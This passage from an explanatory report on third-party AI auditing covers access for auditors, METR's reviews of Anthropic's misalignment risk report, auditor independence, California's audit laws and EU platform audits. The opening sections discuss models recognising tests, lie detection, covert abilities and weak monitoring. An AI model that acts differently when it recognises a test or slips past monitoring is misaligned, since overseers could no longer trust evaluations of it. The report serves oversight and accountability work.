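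Apollo conducts such evaluations for a living, so it benefits from better access, but its main argument is sound. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, and the signs of unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview came from its internal activity. An auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have edited that reasoning or examined that activity. The rule of equal access is also practical, because a developer can't easily call a method impossible or too risky if its own staff already use it.

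Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects black-box results. That assumption is prudent when testing the most capable models for deception, but it would be excessive for many other audits. The helmet detector can't recognize a test, so auditors can count the heads it misses without guarding against that possibility.

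Deep access also helps less than its supporters might expect on some tasks. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which lie detectors with white-box access only slightly outperformed black-box ones. In their own tests on new types of lie, deeper access sometimes made the results worse. On the type where the detectors did no better than guessing, they performed best when they could see word probabilities but no hidden layers. A detector given more internal detail may fit too closely to the lies in its training examples. Detectors trained on more examples also tended to perform slightly worse on new lies.

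This is an argument against relying on one automatic detector, not against giving auditors white-box access. A human auditor with that access can form a suspicion from the model's internal activity and then design a test for it. When negotiating access, the auditor should name the claim at issue and explain what each form of access would add. To check for a fairness gap, being allowed a large number of queries may be more useful than having the weights. Queries alone are unlikely to be enough to verify that a model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

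### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. This is a much broader claim about behaviour than "the model does not deceive users". The company's previous report had rated the same risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

No number of random trials could test that claim directly, because the harm has never happened and one occurrence would be too many. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead argues from several supporting claims in its section on misalignment. It says that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also considers severe misalignment that nobody has detected. Anthropic calls a pervasive form of this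 very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models and its tests of their behaviour. The report also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models were misaligned.

The limitations Anthropic lists include two problems described above. The models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often.

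Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on their view that the models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever their aims, and not on Anthropic's alignment training or its safeguards.

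METR agreed with the "low" risk rating, but had reservations that the rating alone does not show. It could not confirm that the models had no dangerous aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

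The terms of the review explain some of its caution. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's argument without running their own tests. METR (2026), by contrast, had used its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 and non-public evidence when it reviewed an earlier report on sabotage risk in March. For the October review, Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, although they clarified some wording and improved part of the methodology after the company commented.

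An agreement based on a model's limited abilities becomes less secure as models get stronger. It also depends on being able to measure those abilities, and in June METR could not set an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its own tasks. If a later model can do more, Anthropic will have to rely more on the evidence about aims and safeguards, which the reviewers found weakest.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But this time it disputed a specific point, judging it plausible that the models available on 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

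Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the wider assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another auditor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

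## The skills and independence of audit teams

When evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, as METR found at Anthropic, the conclusion depends partly on who interprets it. Readers of an audit therefore need to know whether the auditors could understand the evidence and whether they had a reason to interpret it favourably.

### Who does what

Few people know enough to audit an AI system alone. A new California law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills "collectively", so no single member needs them all. A lead auditor might staff the invented helmet audit as follows (the numbers of days are also invented).

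| Role | Work on the helmet audit | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Agrees the criteria and scope, divides the work, signs the conclusion | 15 |
| Machine-learning engineer | Follows frames through the software, reads the code, reruns the developer's tests | 8 |
| Data engineer | Traces images to their sources, reconciles counts, looks for near-duplicates | 7 |
| Statistician | Sets sample sizes and pass rules beforehand, calculates the uncertainty | 4 |
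| Security specialist | Compares hashes, checks who can alter settings and logs, protects the developer's secrets | 4 |
| Lawyer | Reviews the contract, the legal criteria and the permissions for the images | 3 |
| Site-safety expert | Identifies the most dangerous conditions, checks the labels, supervises staged trials | 14 |
| Interviewer | Questions engineers, support staff, managers and workers, and helps with the trials | 15 |

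That makes 70 person-days, or £70,000 at an invented rate of £1,000 a day. Some people can fill two roles, so a team of five might be enough.

The site trials take the most time. The statistician wants 59 staged occasions at each of 12 sites, and the engineer remembers that the system suppresses repeat alerts for five minutes. With one camera per site, the trials must be five minutes apart, so 59 of them take nearly five hours. Two people need a day at each site, which accounts for 24 of the 70 days. Without the engineer, the team might have staged a trial every minute and counted four out of five as misses.

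The lead auditor must notice when separate findings are related, but doesn't have to be the best engineer. Suppose the interviewer hears that managers keep complaining about false alarms, while the engineer finds thresholds of 0.8 at four sites. Each finding is minor alone, but together they suggest that support staff have been responding to complaints by raising the threshold, which makes the system miss more bare heads.

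Interviewing is a separate skill that technical teams tend to undervalue. A worker may know that scaffolding has blocked camera 3 since Easter, but will probably not mention it to a stranger who arrives with the site manager and a list of yes-or-no questions.

### What a narrow team would miss

A team of only accountants would probably examine the registers well. They would compare the approval log with the settings, notice backdated entries and ask who had accepted each risk. But they might accept the developer's 95 per cent recall because someone had signed the test report, without checking whether the test images were near-copies of the training images. They might also not know to look for the short script that shrinks each frame.

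Engineers would find the script and the copied images, but they would be more likely to miss the late agreement for site 4, because the image file opens normally whether or not the agreement was late. An engineer who finds the wrong threshold at four sites may also help the developer's staff fix it, when the more important finding is that anyone on the support desk could change the threshold. An engineer who helped design the fix is then a poor judge of whether it works.

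Both teams could miss a mistake that is obvious to a safety expert, so the auditor needs someone who knows what a helmet must protect against. Some workers wear bump caps, which look like small helmets and protect the head from a knock against a pipe, but not from a falling load. If the labellers marked bump caps as helmets, the detector learned to accept them, the tests count this as correct, and all the records are consistent.

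### What studies of auditors have found

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), an early attempt to count the profession, listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithmic audits. It also drew on 152 survey responses and interviews with leaders in the field. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

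Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Of those, 12 identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. Respondents could choose several roles, and these numbers add up to 39, so at least 17 of the 56 chose none of the three roles. The labels differ from ISO's. The researchers called contractors second-party auditors and reserved "third-party" for people with no contractual relationship to the company, such as journalists.

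Many people in the sample who did audits didn't fit the usual categories, which suggests the work was unsettled. The sample is too small, and too dependent on who chose to reply, to give reliable percentages for the profession. The researchers recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with New York City's law on hiring tools. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors of hiring tools. Interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors performed. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they suggest that when a law requires an "independent auditor" without defining the term clearly, the people buying and selling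 audits define it for themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

### The qualifications on offer

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for certification bodies, the organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for such bodies. An accreditation body can use it to check whether a certification body has suitable people and procedures. A buyer should therefore ask whether the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since accreditation for another standard is little evidence that it knows about AI.

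ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Its multiple-choice exam covers governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and auditing tools and techniques. Passing the exam shows that someone knows the vocabulary and the usual controls, but not that they can do practical work such as finding a copied test image among 40,000 files.

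A practical exam could test an audit team's competence. The auditing games described earlier used models with planted faults, and an examiner could do the same with a helmet detector, hiding ten faults in its data, code and records. Finding eight of them and reporting no false ones would be better evidence of a team's competence than certificates. The examiner would have to plant different faults for every exam, which is expensive.

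Some accountants are combining their work with that of technical testers. Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, reports in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC now offer a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai argues that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

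The British government addressed audit quality in its September 2025 roadmap. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued the UK's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. Its plans included a group of experts to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. That government has since left office. Even if its successor carries out the plans, a voluntary code would not stop an unqualified firm from selling audits.

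### How independence fails

The usual conflict of interest is that the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. If the helmet developer buys an audit every year, an auditor who keeps the client for five years earns £350,000. Even without a bribe, this can bias the auditor's judgement of a borderline result, because a harsh report might lose them the next four contracts.

Letting a developer choose its auditor can produce misleading results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a bad detector has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one audit, because auditors draw different samples and make different judgements. If the developer privately commissions five audits and the results are independent, the chance that the detector passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The developer can then publish the favourable report and withhold the others. An auditor should therefore ask the client,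 in writing, which other auditors it has approached and what they found.

Two audits of hiring software drew disputes over independence. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that the screening company pymetrics promoted a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had paid for and several of its employees had co-written. Many researchers objected in an open letter. The company did publish the full method and results, so others could check them. HireVue, a competitor, faced criticism for misrepresenting the results of its own audit and requiring readers of the final report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

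Auditors who helped to build a control find it hard to see its faults, and reporting one means admitting a mistake to a client who paid for the work. SaferAI disclosed that it helped to write G42's framework, so readers can discount the score it gave, but they still can't know what score an unconnected assessor would have given.

Staff also move between auditors and developers. Someone who has trained large models at a developer knows which shortcuts people take there, and may be the best person to audit a developer. But they may also have a conflict of interest, because they own shares in their former employer or hope to return. A long ban on such moves would remove much of this conflict, but it would also exclude many qualified candidates.

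### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some plants had to submit yearly environmental audits by private auditors, whom they chose and paid. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative over two years.

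Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent staff repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where someone making up a passing reading would put it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants.

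The experiment is convincing because the researchers chose the groups at random and knew the true readings. But they changed several things together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating the measurements. Adopting only central payment might bring a much smaller improvement.

Most of the arrangement could be used for a product like the helmet detector. A second team can restage trials at a randomly chosen site for little money. If it repeats one trial in ten and an auditor has invented 20 results, it has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of repeating at least one of the invented trials. Many auditors could do the original work, so a central body could assign them at random.

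Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from a frontier model by repeating a measurement, as they could with smoke emissions. It would therefore be hard to pay auditors of frontier developers for accuracy, though a second team could still check facts, such as whether the first team read the transcripts it cited. Assigning auditors at random also requires several qualified, independent teams. If only three teams can do the job and two have worked for the developer, only one is left to assign.

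The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants. Truthful reports to a body without that power might not have changed the plants' behaviour.

### Registers and licences

California has chosen a lighter approach with two laws that the governor approved on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary audit that checks the helmet detector against its sales brochure would probably not count.

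To register, auditors must list their certifications, describe their procedures and give the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy. They don't have to pass an exam or hold a particular qualification, although the state's Government Operations Agency may adopt further professional standards. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report violations.

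Under the conflict-of-interest rules, auditors may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. They may not audit anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. A firm may not assign anyone who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in that job.

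The final text is less strict about auditors who go to work for the auditee. Earlier drafts would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The final text bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they may do so the day after it ends. An auditor who hopes for a job could therefore be lenient during the audit and ask for one afterwards.

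CalMatters' text also has a separate route for licensed accountants. The law treats them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates violations by accountants in good standing. This is sensible for independence, because those standards are older and more detailed than anything in AI auditing. It is less reassuring for competence, because an accounting firm can have an excellent record without employing anyone who can read the helmet system's code. The professional code requires competence too, but the board would need its own machine-learning experts to judge whether the firm had it.

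The second law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to consider existing standards.

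Under SB 813, a designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This prohibits a bonus for a favourable report but leaves in place the more common incentive, the hope of being hired again.

In Virginia, HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at the hearings on California's bills. A licence can require more than registration does, such as a practical test that auditors must pass before they accept a client. It is still undecided whether Virginia's licence would do so.

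Two other remedies address the causes of the problem more directly. The PCAOB inspects completed audits of listed companies and can punish the firms that carried them out. A similar body for AI could draw the helmet auditor's sample again, repeat some trials and read the notes behind a disputed judgement. A funding clearinghouse would collect fees from developers, then choose and pay the auditors, much as in Gujarat.

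| Remedy | Does the auditee still choose and pay? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register (AB 1405) | Yes | The public can see who audits and report misconduct | No entry test |
| Voluntary designation (SB 813) | Yes | The state can check expertise and conflicts | Developers can ignore it |
| Licence (Virginia is studying this) | Depends on the law | Could keep out unqualified auditors | Could also shrink a small market |
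| Oversight body | Usually | Someone checks the audits themselves | Needs the same scarce experts |
| Clearinghouse | No | Auditors don't depend on pleasing the client | Whoever runs it becomes powerful |

### Cost, capture and scarce talent

Business groups have criticised registration as premature. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 at a hearing because there were no objective standards for judging auditors' quality. The Chamber warned that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The final law requires auditors to use widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the objection is still partly valid. But waiting for complete standards would leave buyers with even less information, and the state could use complaints about registered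 auditors to learn which standards it most needs.

Cost is a more serious worry for small companies. A £70,000 audit is trivial for a frontier developer but might take a large part of a helmet company's profit. Desai warns that there will be gaps across the market if smaller developers can't afford assurance. SB 813 requires the agency to let companies reuse an audit that meets similar requirements elsewhere, as far as practicable. Reusing audits is a good way to cut costs, provided someone checks that the earlier audit covered the same version and had the same scope.

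Capture occurs when the companies under scrutiny gain influence over the rules. SB 813 requires working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know things nobody else does, and competitors may expose one another's excuses. But their companies share an interest in criteria they can all meet. The state could reduce the risk of capture by publishing each group's proposals with the names of their supporters.

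A weak scheme could also protect developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that poorly constructed assessment systems could help AI companies more than people. Under SB 813, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a case about harm. If a helmet developer showed a jury a favourable audit that never covered night shifts, the injured worker's lawyer would have to explain why the audit was weak evidence.

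The shortage of qualified people limits every remedy. An oversight body would hire from the same small group as the auditors and developers, and a strict licence might leave no one allowed to audit some systems. Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy point out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) that it is notoriously difficult to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Training can't fill this gap where the methods don't exist yet.

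A clearinghouse with repeat checks is probably the best arrangement for ordinary products such as helmet detectors, because many teams can do the work and there are right answers to check the results against. For frontier developers, it may be more practical to start with multi-year contracts that the developer cannot cancel over a finding it dislikes. The auditor would still depend on the developer for money, but a harsh report would no longer put next year's fee at risk.

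### What the White House accord leaves undefined

The largest American developers have to find auditors well before either California law takes full effect. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

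webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

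The accord follows the structure of a financial audit without most of the rules that make one credible. Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is accurate. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and still say it had kept its promise. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would also let a company commission an evaluation instead of an audit.

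The four layers also include no duty to publish. The auditor reports to the company's directors, who can act on bad news but have little reason to share it.

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also aim for the board committee to meet by the January date to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

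An auditor could sign a contract a month before the client has written the standards for the controls under audit. The auditor should therefore insist that the contract let them reject standards too vague to test, and tell the board committee if the client refuses to change them.

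## What an audit report says and what follows from it

The directors who receive the reports promised in the White House accord will have to use them to decide what their company must fix. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for such reports, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Diakopoulos adds that in a strong audit, the auditor makes clear which questions they did not ask, which thresholds applied and where the data or sampling were weak. A report on the invented helmet system might contain the following.

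| Part | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Cameras, detector, alerts and managers' responses at 12 sites in June 2026 |
| Criteria | At each site, an alert within 30 seconds in at least 95% of cases, and at most ten false alarms a day. Written approval of every threshold |
| Version examined | Detector 3.2, with the hashes of its weights, program and settings |
| Access given | All scores, logs and settings, and interviews with nine staff. No records of the pretrained model's training images |
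| Methods | 59 staged trials per site, 299 image records traced, 72 monthly test sheets read |
| Findings | One serious, three moderate, six minor |
| Conclusion | The system did not meet the criteria |
| Limits | All trials took place in daylight, so the conclusion does not cover night shifts |

The entry on access lets readers tell whether the auditor found no problems or was unable to look for them. If the developer refuses to show its complaint records, for example, the auditor should say so there.

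Grading findings by severity keeps a missing test sheet from looking as important as a disabled alarm. Auditees often accept the facts of a finding but ask the auditor to lower its grade, so the parties should define the grades in the contract. In the helmet audit, "serious" could mean that a worker may be unprotected now.

### One finding in full

The invented report's serious finding might read:

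- Finding 1: support staff can weaken the detector without approval
- Criterion: the safety lead must approve every threshold in writing
- Evidence: on 16 June the threshold was 0.8 at four of the 12 sites, while the approval log listed 0.6 for all of them. A support employee changed the threshold on a spare camera without approval while an auditor watched
- Cause: the settings page accepts any value from any support account. Staff raised the threshold after managers complained about false alarms
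- Consequence: in the developer's own test, the detector missed 18 per cent of bare heads at 0.8, compared with 5 per cent at 0.6
- Recommendation: restore 0.6 at the four sites within two days. Within a month, make the settings page refuse unapproved changes and keep a record of old values

The cause is the easiest part for auditors to leave out. If the report omitted it, the developer could reset four numbers, and staff would raise them again after the next complaint. In the recommendation, the auditor specifies what the settings page must do but not how to program it, because they will later have to judge whether the repair works.

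### How sure the auditor is, and of what

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and many AI auditors have borrowed them. (The AI Assurance Levels described earlier are a separate scale.) For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a conclusion directly, such as "In our opinion, the system met the criteria." The conclusion carries a high level of confidence but is not a guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviewing people and reviewing documents, and writes something like "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the system did not meet the criteria."

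An auditor who has looked at very little can truthfully write the second sentence, even though it sounds almost as good as the first. Suppose the helmet auditor checked the settings at only two of the 12 sites, chosen at random. The auditor would have a 42 per cent chance of missing all four sites with the wrong threshold.

The conclusion usually takes one of four forms. A positive, or unqualified, conclusion means that the auditee met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified conclusion means that it met them except for a stated problem. A negative, or adverse, conclusion means that the problem was too serious or widespread to be treated as an exception. A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide. The helmet system gets a negative conclusion because a third of the sites failed on the main safety measure. If one old camera had been the only fault,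 a qualified conclusion would have been fair.

None of these forms covers matters outside the criteria, but readers tend to forget this as the conclusion is repeated. Suppose the developer fixes the thresholds and passes a second audit. The auditor writes that version 3.2 met three criteria at 12 sites in daylight. The developer claims in a press release that "an independent audit confirmed our detection rate", and a year later its brochure describes the system as "independently audited for safety". A firm that works mostly at night buys the system because of the brochure, although the detector missed 30 per cent of bare heads in the developer's night-time footage. The contract can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to quote a summary written by the auditor, including the limits.

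### The yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, has produced a large public collection of audit reports. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as "very large", with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the law, the audit report is public. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Services designated in 2024 had their first audit reports due in 2025, so ChatGPT's first will probably appear in 2027.

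Several audited duties concern recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in plain language the main parameters behind its recommendations, and let users choose among any options it offers. Article 38 requires an option that does not rely on profiling the user. Articles 34 and 35 require the platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or elections, including those its recommender system creates.

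Auditors have tested the same duty in very different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. YouTube's auditors at EY wrote that they had inspected the recommendations before and after changing a user's options and that the options made a difference, but did not say how large. Another EY team, in nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, wrote that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender system to say whether the options had worked throughout the period.

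TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones on similar or weaker evidence. Platforms therefore fared worse when their auditors were candid. However, four reports are a small sample, and Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors also simulate users and record how the system responds. For example, an auditor could run two groups of accounts that behave identically, switch off profiling for one group, and compare the groups' feeds over several weeks. This method doesn't rely on the platform's own explanations, which can be wrong. They cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

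### What the second round concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round. KPMG also carries out these audits, so it has an interest in how the results look. It found that 79 per cent of conclusions on individual obligations were positive, 15 per cent were "positive with comments" and 6 per cent were negative, compared with 72, 17 and 11 per cent a year earlier. Each year's figures add up to 100 per cent, so they appear to leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion.

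The overall opinions look much worse because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Nineteen were negative, one was positive, one was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received none. Google objects in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) that this rule hides its real level of compliance. EY found that five Google services met 331 of the 352 obligations it tested, or 94 per cent, but all five received a negative opinion.

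Google has a point, because readers learn little from a verdict that 19 of 23 services share. But the 94 per cent is no better as a summary, because it weights a duty to translate the terms of service the same as a duty to assess risks to children. The individual findings are more informative. For instance, EY found that 24 of YouTube's 33 sets of terms were not available in all 24 official EU languages.

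Some findings rest on small samples. EY sampled 30 replies that Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping had sent to people after rejecting their reports of illegal content. Two did not explain how to challenge the decision. That is 6.7 per cent, above the 5 per cent that EY treated as material, so the result was negative. If an auditor compares the error rate in a sample of 30 with a 5 per cent limit, a service that fails in 10 per cent of all cases has an 18 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails in only 2 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of a negative result.

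On recommender systems, KPMG found no negative conclusions in the second round, though it thought platforms still explained too little about how much weight each parameter has. These checks can be narrow, covering how clearly a platform describes its recommendations but not whether they are harmful. For example, Google Maps had described "recency" as "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities", and EY advised it to use the word "recency". The advice is useful because users would be unlikely to guess from the original phrase that the feed favours new posts.

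In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its feed shows users one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). This doesn't contradict the audits of Articles 27 and 38, because a platform can describe its parameters accurately and still recommend harmful sequences. The lack of negative conclusions in those audits therefore didn't show that the feeds were safe.

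### What critics found missing

Critics complain most about the audits of Articles 34 and 35. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 first-round reports and finds that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that platforms and auditors disclosed too little about their data, metrics and methods.

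Auditors can reply that the law sets no clear benchmarks for these duties. Platforms therefore write their own, which can suit their interests. For example, the law bans showing ads based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. According to Solarova and colleagues, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram took this to refer to the age the user had stated, but a 12-year-old can enter a false birth year.

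EY's second-round work for Google has a related weakness. EY gave all five services "positive with comments" on risk assessment, but recommended that Google document its risk scores well enough for an auditor to reproduce them. Because EY had trouble reproducing the scores, its positive conclusion about them may not be firmly supported.

### How long a conclusion stays valid

An audit's conclusions are already months old when they are published. EY's second audit of Google covered June 2024 to May 2025. EY finished in late August, and that round of reports came out in late November and early December. A user who read one at that time was learning how a recommender system had worked six to 18 months earlier. BDO, which audited the social network X, warns in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) that digital services can change quickly and that compliance may deteriorate after the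 period examined.

Brundage and colleagues propose reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, in addition to continuous monitoring, such as the nightly hash checks suggested for the helmet cameras. They also want auditors to examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, in depth at regular intervals.

For the helmet system, an accident, the start of night shifts, or any change that invalidates the earlier result would trigger a review. The auditor does not need to repeat everything each time. Rescoring stored footage and running a few staged trials might be enough for a new threshold, but new weights could change any result.

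Neither monitoring nor triggers would catch every problem. For example, the dark winter shifts don't change any hash or count as an event, so the auditor also needs to retest on fixed dates, including one in December. The report can carry an expiry date as well.

### New York City leaves publication to employers

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of yearly bias audits of their hiring tools and to notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The law's weak point is that each employer first decides for itself whether its software is covered. If a company's website has no audit on it, an outsider can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or doesn't use a covered tool.

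In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

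The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department's reviews therefore missed most of what other reviewers could find. This doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the violations are only potential and one company could account for several. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the department agreed to adopt most of them.

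The DSA avoids part of this problem because the Commission publishes the list of designated services. When KPMG found no audit reports from the shopping platform Temu or the pornography site XNXX by December 2025, anyone could see that they were missing. New York could achieve something similar by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. The city could then investigate false statements. So far it has ordered more research through New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

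### Who checks the repairs

A finding has little value if nobody checks whether the auditee fixed the problem. In the helmet audit, the developer might say that the settings page now blocks unapproved changes. Before closing the finding, the auditor should try to make an unapproved change, check that the four sites are back at 0.6, and repeat the 59 trials at each site. Until then, an accurate status would be "the developer reports that it has fixed this".

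Under the DSA, a platform responds to its auditor in an implementation report, which describes its fixes or explains why it won't make them. BDO states that it gives no assurance on X's implementation report. Outsiders might therefore not check a fix until the next yearly audit.

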